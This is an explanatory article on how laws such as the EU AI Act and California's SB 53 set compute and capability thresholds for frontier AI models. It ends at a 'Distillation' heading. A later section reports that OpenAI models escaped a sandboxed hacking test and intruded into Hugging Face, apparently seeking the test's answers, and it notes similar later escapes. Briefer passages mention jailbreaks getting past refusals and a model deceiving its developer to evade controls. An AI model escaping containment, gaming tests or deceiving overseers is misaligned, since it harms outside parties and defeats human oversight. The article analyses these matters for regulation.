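# Writing AI capability thresholds into rules without a complete list of abilities

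## What a capability threshold does, and why abilities cannot all be listed

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which a law or company policy imposes a duty, usually on the model's developer. Governments and AI companies began writing such thresholds in 2023, chiefly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A model that can write software and explain biochemistry may also be able to help someone break into a power grid or culture a pathogen. The people who write the rules want stronger safeguards on models like that, without requiring the same of every spam filter and translation program. But nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model can do. Its developer finds some abilities by testing, and other people discover more after release.

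### The parts of a threshold

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models may cause. The rule has a trigger, a measurement, a duty and a decision-maker.

The trigger is the measurable fact that puts the rule into effect. In the EU AI Act it is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a model below that threshold can still qualify on the evidence of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and other technical tools. The European Commission decides the cases that the count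 does not settle, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider of a qualifying model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Each part can fail while the others work. A developer may count its operations correctly, but the count may still be a poor indicator of what the model can do. A regulator may know that a model is dangerous but lack the power to classify it as dangerous.

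The compute threshold in the AI Act determines which models the law covers. Other thresholds determine which safeguards a covered model needs. The original 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did this by pairing specific abilities with specific safety measures. Regulators need to be able to apply a coverage threshold early and with little effort, ideally before training, to models that nobody has yet studied. A threshold for safeguards can be applied later, once test results are available, but it has to specify the particular danger, because protecting a model from thieves takes different work from stopping it from helping a customer with a toxin.

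### Compute, capability and risk

Thresholds also differ in what they measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds and capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold for AI might state that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Older industries have such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

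Rule-writers care about harm, but training compute and capability are easier to measure, so they serve as proxies. Training compute is a proxy for capability because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Capability is in turn an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability generally cannot be measured until the model exists. Reliable risk estimates would be the best guide, but estimates for AI are still poor, and a company that must stay under a risk limit has an incentive to produce low ones.

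Koessler and colleagues therefore give each measure its own job. Compute works as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Capability triggers the safeguards. Risk helps to set the capability levels, in three steps:

1. The company or regulator fixes how much risk is acceptable.
2. It traces the paths by which an ability could lead to harm (a "risk model").
3. It finds the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit.

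Without such a procedure, a company may set its biology threshold at a much higher level of risk than its hacking threshold without noticing. Companies have mostly settled on the middle measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reported in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) that capability thresholds were the most common kind in company safety policies.

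A risk threshold can be set without a complete list of abilities, because a death counts the same whichever ability led to it. The missing list becomes a problem at the second step, when somebody has to trace the paths from abilities to harm. Nobody can trace a path from an ability they have not thought of. Koessler and colleagues concede that a comprehensive risk model is extremely difficult to build for a general-purpose technology, and suggest starting with a few key scenarios.

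### What it means for a model to have a capability

A rule that depends on what a model "can do" needs to define those words. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that having an ability is not the same as succeeding when asked. A model may succeed by luck, since even a program that produces random words will occasionally give a correct answer. It may also succeed because it memorised the test during training. And a model may fail because of the test conditions, just as an expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may misjudge one in a badly lit room without having lost the ability.

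Their own account is roughly that a model can do a task if it would succeed when made to try. More precisely, there must be some circumstances in which the model succeeds reliably, over many instances of the task, whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They call this "trying" for convenience and do not commit themselves to models having intentions. A tester can check for it by varying the question. Suppose a model gives 57 as the sum of 23 and 34. If the answer changes when the tester replaces 23 with 24, but stays the same when the tester only rewords the question, then addition is a good explanation of the output. If the user had told the model to reply 57 to everything, the answer would still be right, but it would not change with the numbers.

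Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal is evidence about a model's propensity (what it tends to do) rather than about whether it has a dangerous ability. Users have repeatedly found "jailbreak" prompts that get a refusing model to answer.

"Some circumstances" covers the wording of the prompt, the method for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities, and the software around the model, such as a search engine or a program that runs the model's code. A tester can establish that a model has an ability by finding one set of circumstances in which it reliably succeeds, but would have to rule out every set to establish that the ability is absent. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and a weak effort at it can make a capable model look harmless.

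Researchers disagree to some extent about whether a model's tools are part of the model or part of its circumstances. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model and treat the tools as background, though they allow that very elaborate software around a network may amount to a new model. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Anyone writing a legal threshold has to choose between these approaches, because the same network could fall below the threshold without tools and above it with them.

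The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will probably fail a single trial and look incapable. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Whether this helps an attacker depends on how easily they can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a break-in to a computer but much harder for a recipe that needs a laboratory. Harding and Sharadin accept that different abilities should require different levels of reliability, and that for some harmful abilities even a single success may be a concern.

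The wording of a prompt can greatly change how capable a model appears. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) tested text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI was already offering to customers, on arithmetic word problems. When simply asked for the answer, the model solved 17.7% of the problems in a set called MultiArith. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", which made it write out its reasoning before answering, raised the figure to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, the figure rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The model had not been retrained, and any user could have added the sentence. If a rule had set its threshold at, say, 50% on MultiArith, the same model would have fallen below it with the first prompt and above it with the second.

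### Two attempts at a full inventory

One response to surprises like this is to identify the basic abilities behind all tasks and measure those. If the list were complete, a new task would only require a new combination of abilities already on it.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) is the most thorough attempt. It defines 18 scales for the demands a task can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, the task's unusualness and its length. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 test questions on every scale and checked its ratings against human ones. An AI system's ability profile comes from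 running it on the same questions and measuring how its success falls as each demand rises.

The method predicts whether a system will succeed at a task by comparing the two profiles. In the simplest version, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low. In practice, the researchers trained a statistical model to make the comparison and tested it on 15 language models. They scored it by how often it rated a question the system got right above one the system got wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks it had not seen. It did better on unfamiliar material than the other methods they tried, and it is a real advance on using an average score alone. But its predictions get weaker as tasks become less familiar,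 and a regulator worried about unlisted abilities needs predictions about unfamiliar tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It measures this using ten broad abilities, each weighted at 10%, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard map of human intelligence that psychologists derived from decades of mental tests. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Those scores are now old, and the structure of the measure matters more for thresholds.

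Neither inventory is complete, and both groups say so. Hendrycks and colleagues call their account of intelligence "not exhaustive". Zhou and colleagues note that their scales cover navigation only partly and leave out robotics and models that work with images or sound, and they invite others to add scales for safety. The Google DeepMind framework also has ten faculties, but not the same ten, and Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that humans lack.

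Statistics cannot produce a complete list of abilities either. The ADeLe Team, which developed the 18 scales, cites three studies that looked for the underlying abilities of language models in their test scores and found one, two and three abilities respectively. The studies' method relies on differences within a group of models, so it cannot detect an ability that nearly all of them lack, as they would when a newly dangerous ability first appears.

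Even if a later version covered every faculty, it would not show which hazards a model poses. A regulator could know a model's working memory and reasoning scores exactly and still not know whether the model can guide a novice through growing a virus. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this distinction and define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, saying that such systems could arrive before or after it. To get from faculties to hazards, somebody would still have to write the original list of hazards.

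Faculties also combine. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and a serious cyberattack presumably draws on most of the scales at once. Six levels on each of 18 scales make about 100 trillion possible profiles. Most of these will never describe a real task, since the scales are correlated, but the 16,108 questions can only sample the rest. Tools can also make up for a weak faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use external search to compensate for unreliable recall, and very long prompts to compensate for missing long-term memory. A low score on one faculty is therefore weak evidence of what the whole system cannot do.

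Testers also cannot test every hazard directly instead of testing the faculties. Harding and Sharadin observe that most abilities of interest have no benchmark, because benchmarks take a lot of work to build. Some abilities may never have a good one. Few humans can make new scientific discoveries, for example, and the right answers are not known in advance. Designing new pathogens is another example, because it would be dangerous to train a model that might have that ability.

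### Two errors, and two ways of writing the law

If no list of abilities is complete, every threshold will sometimes misclassify models. It can be what lawyers call underinclusive and miss a dangerous model, which then reaches the public without safeguards. It can also be overinclusive and cover a harmless model, whose developer then pays for tests and security that protect nobody. A compute threshold can be both, since, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, it may leave out small models with harmful abilities while overwhelming evaluators with large models that have only benign ones.

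Moving the threshold up or down reduces one kind of error but increases the other. California's SB 1047, a bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, shows that a small change in wording can do this. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* with enough computation to be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. The second clause was meant to catch efficient models that a count of operations would miss. The final version dropped it and covered only models that passed the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which would have spared cheap models as computing prices fell. How much either error matters depends on what the rule requires. Covering a harmless model does little damage if its developer only has to file a report, but much more if the developer has to delay the release.

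A related choice is between what lawyers call a rule and a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, sets out in advance what is required, in terms anyone can check. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, has to be judged case by case. People know what a rule requires of them, but it covers only what its authors foresaw. A standard can cover a danger nobody foresaw, but it leaves people unsure beforehand what complies and open to dispute afterwards. So cautious companies may do more than the law requires, and others may break it without meaning to.

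President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained both a standard and a compute threshold. The standard covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. It gave weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as examples, so an unlisted danger could still count. But developers could not be sure in advance whether a given model met that description, so the order used the compute threshold for its reporting duties until the Department of Commerce could write a better test.

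Precise rules can also become outdated. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how the United States restricted supercomputer exports in the 1990s by the number of operations the machines could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, so the government had to raise the limit repeatedly, and eventually the measure stopped being useful. The AI Act guards against this by supplementing its rule with a standard. The Commission may amend the compute threshold, and it may designate a model that falls below it after weighing seven criteria, including training data quality, evaluation results and the number of users.

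## How compute thresholds are written and counted

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute to help developers tell whether a model is general-purpose, because the Commission concluded that a precise list of the required capabilities was "not feasible". It called compute an imperfect proxy, but the most suitable one for now, and warned that its approach may change.

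### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this choice, mostly on practical grounds. Developers can estimate compute before training because they book their chips well in advance, and the estimate costs little. A company that rents out the chips can later confirm how much a developer used them without learning how the model works. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without needing a special exemption.

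Compute thresholds are also hard to cheat. If a developer cuts compute to stay below a threshold but keeps the same design and training method, its model will generally be less capable, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

Compute thresholds are of little use unless compute tracks ability. The evidence that it does comes from "scaling laws", which are measured relationships between the compute a developer uses and the model's loss, the size of its errors when it predicts data. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, while abilities improve much less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 × 10^22 operations the scores jumped well above chance, and they kept rising with scale. Some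 researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. But this marking is often appropriate, because a nearly correct answer to a sum is still wrong.

So compute predicts a model's general level fairly well but its particular abilities poorly. For that reason Heim and Koessler, too, want compute used mainly as a first filter. They would also accept precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as a developer can remove them if tests show they are unnecessary.

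### Counting the operations

Compute in this sense is a total amount of calculation, whereas a chip's performance is how fast it calculates. The usual unit of compute is FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. An Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used for AI training in the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion of these operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

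For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

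Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but about a third of the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

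The word "active" matters for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. The European Commission gives the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token, and there it uses the total number of parameters. Its more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, and parameters that a token skips add almost nothing to that product. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses only 40 billion for any one token therefore has a count of about 3.6 × 10^24. Using the total in the formula would overstate the count tenfold and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

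With a compute threshold, rule-writers also don't need to set separate limits on model size and the amount of training data. The Commission's examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters, which took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, and one with only 600 million, which took 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model needed more operations because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens.

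A developer can also count operations from its hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reached. One image model in the Commission's examples took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. Assuming a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 operations. At that speed, 10,000 A100s would need about eleven weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about two years to reach 10^26.

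The Commission accepts either method, or any other, if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. This leaves doubt near the threshold, because a run estimated at 9 × 10^24 may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler think such details matter little. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, and at that pace it grows 30% in about ten weeks.

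### What the law adds to the count

The worked examples cover only pre-training, the long first training run on a huge amount of data. Developers then train the model further, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They may also use one model to write "synthetic" training data for another.

The AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission reads this as a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by merging the parameters of existing models, it must include the compute used to train them.

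Generating synthetic data can push a model over a compute threshold. Suppose the developer of the 40-billion-parameter model has its 400-billion-parameter model generate 10 trillion tokens, and uses the best trillion as part of the smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 8 × 10^24, operations. The smaller model's total rises from 3.6 × 10^24 to 1.16 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. More than two-thirds of that total comes from generating synthetic data, most of which the developer discarded.

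The developer could have left those trillion tokens out of the count if someone had already published them. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Developers may also leave out compute used for safety tests, or for experiments that contributed only lessons for the researchers. In "distillation", a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent". The compute used to train the parent does not count toward the small model's total, so the small model can stay below the threshold even when its parent is far above it.

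Every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision. Using less precise numbers can make chips work faster, but it does not reduce a developer's operation count.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data. A developer could therefore correctly calculate different totals for the same model under the EU and California rules.

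Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, for three reasons. Scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, and there is no comparable evidence for a cumulative total. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so they would have to keep recounting. Finally, later training added little compute, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. This third reason is now weaker, because leading developers have since put much more of their compute into reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler's own figures also raise a difficulty with it, since they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Leaving out the later operations misses this gain entirely, though counting them would capture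 little of it.

### Models that another company modifies

Many companies adapt models they did not build. The AI Act does not specify when such a company takes on the original developer's duties, so the European Commission supplied a test. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is more than 1.2 × 10^25 for the model at 3.6 × 10^25. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties.

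The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more operations than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed figure would treat the two unequally. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a fixed figure, so that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. A company adapting the 3.6 × 10^25 model would then reach the limit with little more than a quarter of the compute it could have used if it had known the true figure. The test is therefore stricter when the original developer keeps its compute secret. In 2025, though, the Commission thought few modifications would be large enough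 to reach either limit.

Later work by the original developer adds to the existing model's compute count and does not create a new model. The developer has to keep track of the total for as long as the model is in use.

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. On a natural reading, this excludes a company that lightly adapts somebody else's frontier model, no matter how capable the adapted model is.

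### Where 10^26 came from, and who uses it now

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, it was the first compute threshold any government put into effect. Companies training a model above it had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of their safety tests.

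Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed the order's 10^26 threshold at that point. She sees no strong technical basis for that threshold or for the definitions that followed. By her account, the first model to exceed it was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. State lawmakers had taken up the number by then.

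New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a spending test. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer also had to have spent more than $100 million on computing for its frontier models. The law also covered some distilled models, if the developer had spent at least $5 million distilling them from a frontier model.

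The governor had already negotiated changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The changes removed the cost test and the distillation clause and adopted California's definition of a frontier model. They also adopted California's revenue test for "large" developers, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as replacing a test based on compute. The changes make it easier to comply with both states' laws, but New York's no longer has the distillation clause, which was aimed directly at models that a count of operations misses.

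Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which according to Maldonado matches California's definition. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would apply nearly the same wording nationwide. Its text of 22 July 2026 sets a threshold of 10^26, counts later training, and would let the Department of Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Effect of passing it |
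|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | 10^25 floating-point operations | The law presumes "high impact capabilities"; the developer may contest this |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The model is a frontier model by definition |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 10^26, as in California | As in California |
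| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 10^26, as in California | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Proposed; text of July 2026 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The model would be a frontier model by definition |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also bases safety duties on cumulative training compute. The Act leaves the threshold to presidential decree, and the accompanying decree set it at 10^26.

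The American texts count both floating-point operations and integer operations, which use whole numbers. Nearly all training uses floating-point arithmetic today, but Heim and Koessler note that this could change. Under the American wording, a developer that switched to integer arithmetic would still have its operations counted.

Each of these laws also limits the kind of model it covers. The American definitions cover only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for general use. In the EU, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if it passes a lower threshold of 10^23 training operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The model must also be able to do a wide range of tasks, so a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 operations to train.

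### The EU presumption, step by step

In California, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, even if its developer shows that it is weak. The EU's threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, although the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page describes it as "currently under review".

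The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model must estimate its training compute before pre-training begins. Once it knows that the total will pass 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, here 3.6 × 10^25, and explain how the developer calculated it. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, but must keep tracking its compute in case the total rises above the threshold.

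**Rebuttal.** The developer may send arguments with its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof. It might submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and the European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. The developer cannot use its safeguards as an argument against classification, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk and needs them.

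A developer that wants to rebut the presumption before training has to predict abilities that nobody can yet measure. The comparison with "the most advanced models" can help its case, because that standard rises over time. A model that would have been at the frontier in 2024 may be well behind it now. The Commission also considers how far the count exceeds the threshold, so the case should be easier to make at 1.1 × 10^25 than at 3.6 × 10^25.

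The Commission decides whether the developer's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If it intends to reject them, it must first send the developer a draft of the decision and hear its reply. If it rejects them, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a developer cannot delay them by filing a weak case. If it accepts them, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

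Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can designate models that nobody has reported, as well as models below the threshold. If it designates a model below the threshold, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

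For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not punish a developer that stayed silent. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

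## What compute thresholds miss and what they catch by mistake

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some had used far less than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. California, New York and Illinois count a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, so their laws leave out some of the world's most capable models.

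McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, which California also counts, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have passed 10^26.

An outsider in *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, estimates that training Mythos took about 10^27 operations. The estimate assumes a cluster of roughly 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a combined peak of 4 × 10^20 operations per second. Three months at 40% of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The estimate's weak point is its guess about how much hardware Anthropic used for one training run, and McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimate the company's compute.

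If Mythos did pass the threshold, Anthropic is a "frontier developer" under California's SB 53. But some of SB 53's duties apply to individual models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but it need not publish one for a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even if that model outperforms an older one above the threshold.

Anthropic's models were below the threshold in early 2025 too. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, wrote in a note quoted on Willison's weblog that Anthropic had told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model, but that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most of the company's releases were still below the threshold.

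Outsiders cannot check McCandlish's figures, because AI companies usually keep their compute totals secret. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to advertise its efficiency. But McCandlish used the figures to argue for a lower threshold that he expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to the test.

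McCandlish says that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left this incident outside regulation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives different reasons: SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI says it is "far from clear" whether SB 53 covered the incident, and notes that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm.

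The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out, and it must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and not deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion for such evaluations applied.

These explanations are compatible, because an incident has to meet several conditions before a developer must report it. All the definitions require a frontier model, so an incident involving a model below the 10^26 threshold is excluded regardless of harm. But lowering the threshold would not have settled whether this incident had to be reported, since the harm requirement and the exclusion for evaluations would have remained. The incident is therefore weaker evidence against the compute threshold than McCandlish's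 account suggests.

People disagree less about whether the law should have applied. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it a month later, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The problem has grown since July. A November press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

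### How efficiency erodes a threshold

McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms, not just more compute. Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from fewer operations, through better model designs, training methods or data. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls while the legal threshold stays the same.

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take a twenty-seventh of that, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, a little over three years before McCandlish's disclosure. At this rate, a developer could now match a 10^26 model of that time with a training run well below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

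The assumption of threefold progress is close to the best-known estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Over three years, that range makes a large difference:

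| Time for required compute to halve | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years for what took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 |

At the slow end of the range for the rate of progress, the EU's threshold would still cover the 2023 ability, but at the fast end a developer could reach that ability with less than a tenth of the EU's figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the rate was about fourfold a year, which gives 1.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Ho and colleagues' data are only a rough guide to the present rate because they end in 2023, before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning.

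A single rate may also be the wrong way to describe the progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The important innovations they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and innovations that other researchers had measured added less than another tenfold. Most of the remainder came from the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Once the researchers allowed for this, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

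Suppose, for example, that an innovation halves the compute needed at 10^20 operations, and that this factor of two doubles with every hundredfold increase in scale. The innovation would then cut the compute needed by a factor of four at 10^22, eight at 10^24 and 16 at 10^26. A university training small models would see little of the progress that a large company sees.

For compute thresholds, this is reassuring about small developers, who are catching up more slowly than the headline rate implies. It is much less reassuring about companies that train at 10^25 FLOP, because they already work at a scale where the gains are large. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to the largest training runs, so the size of the effect in those runs is uncertain.

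Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), point out that efficiency gains also help the companies with the most compute, which gives defenders of compute thresholds another answer to the erosion argument. The same improvements that let more developers reach an old level of ability can let the leaders reach a new one. If the leaders keep training above the threshold, new dangers should appear in their models first, giving governments some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up.

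This argument was stronger before December 2026. It depends on the leading developers using their efficiency to train better models at the same or greater scale. Anthropic evidently used some of its efficiency to train models that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, which would make any fixed threshold become outdated sooner.

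### Distillation

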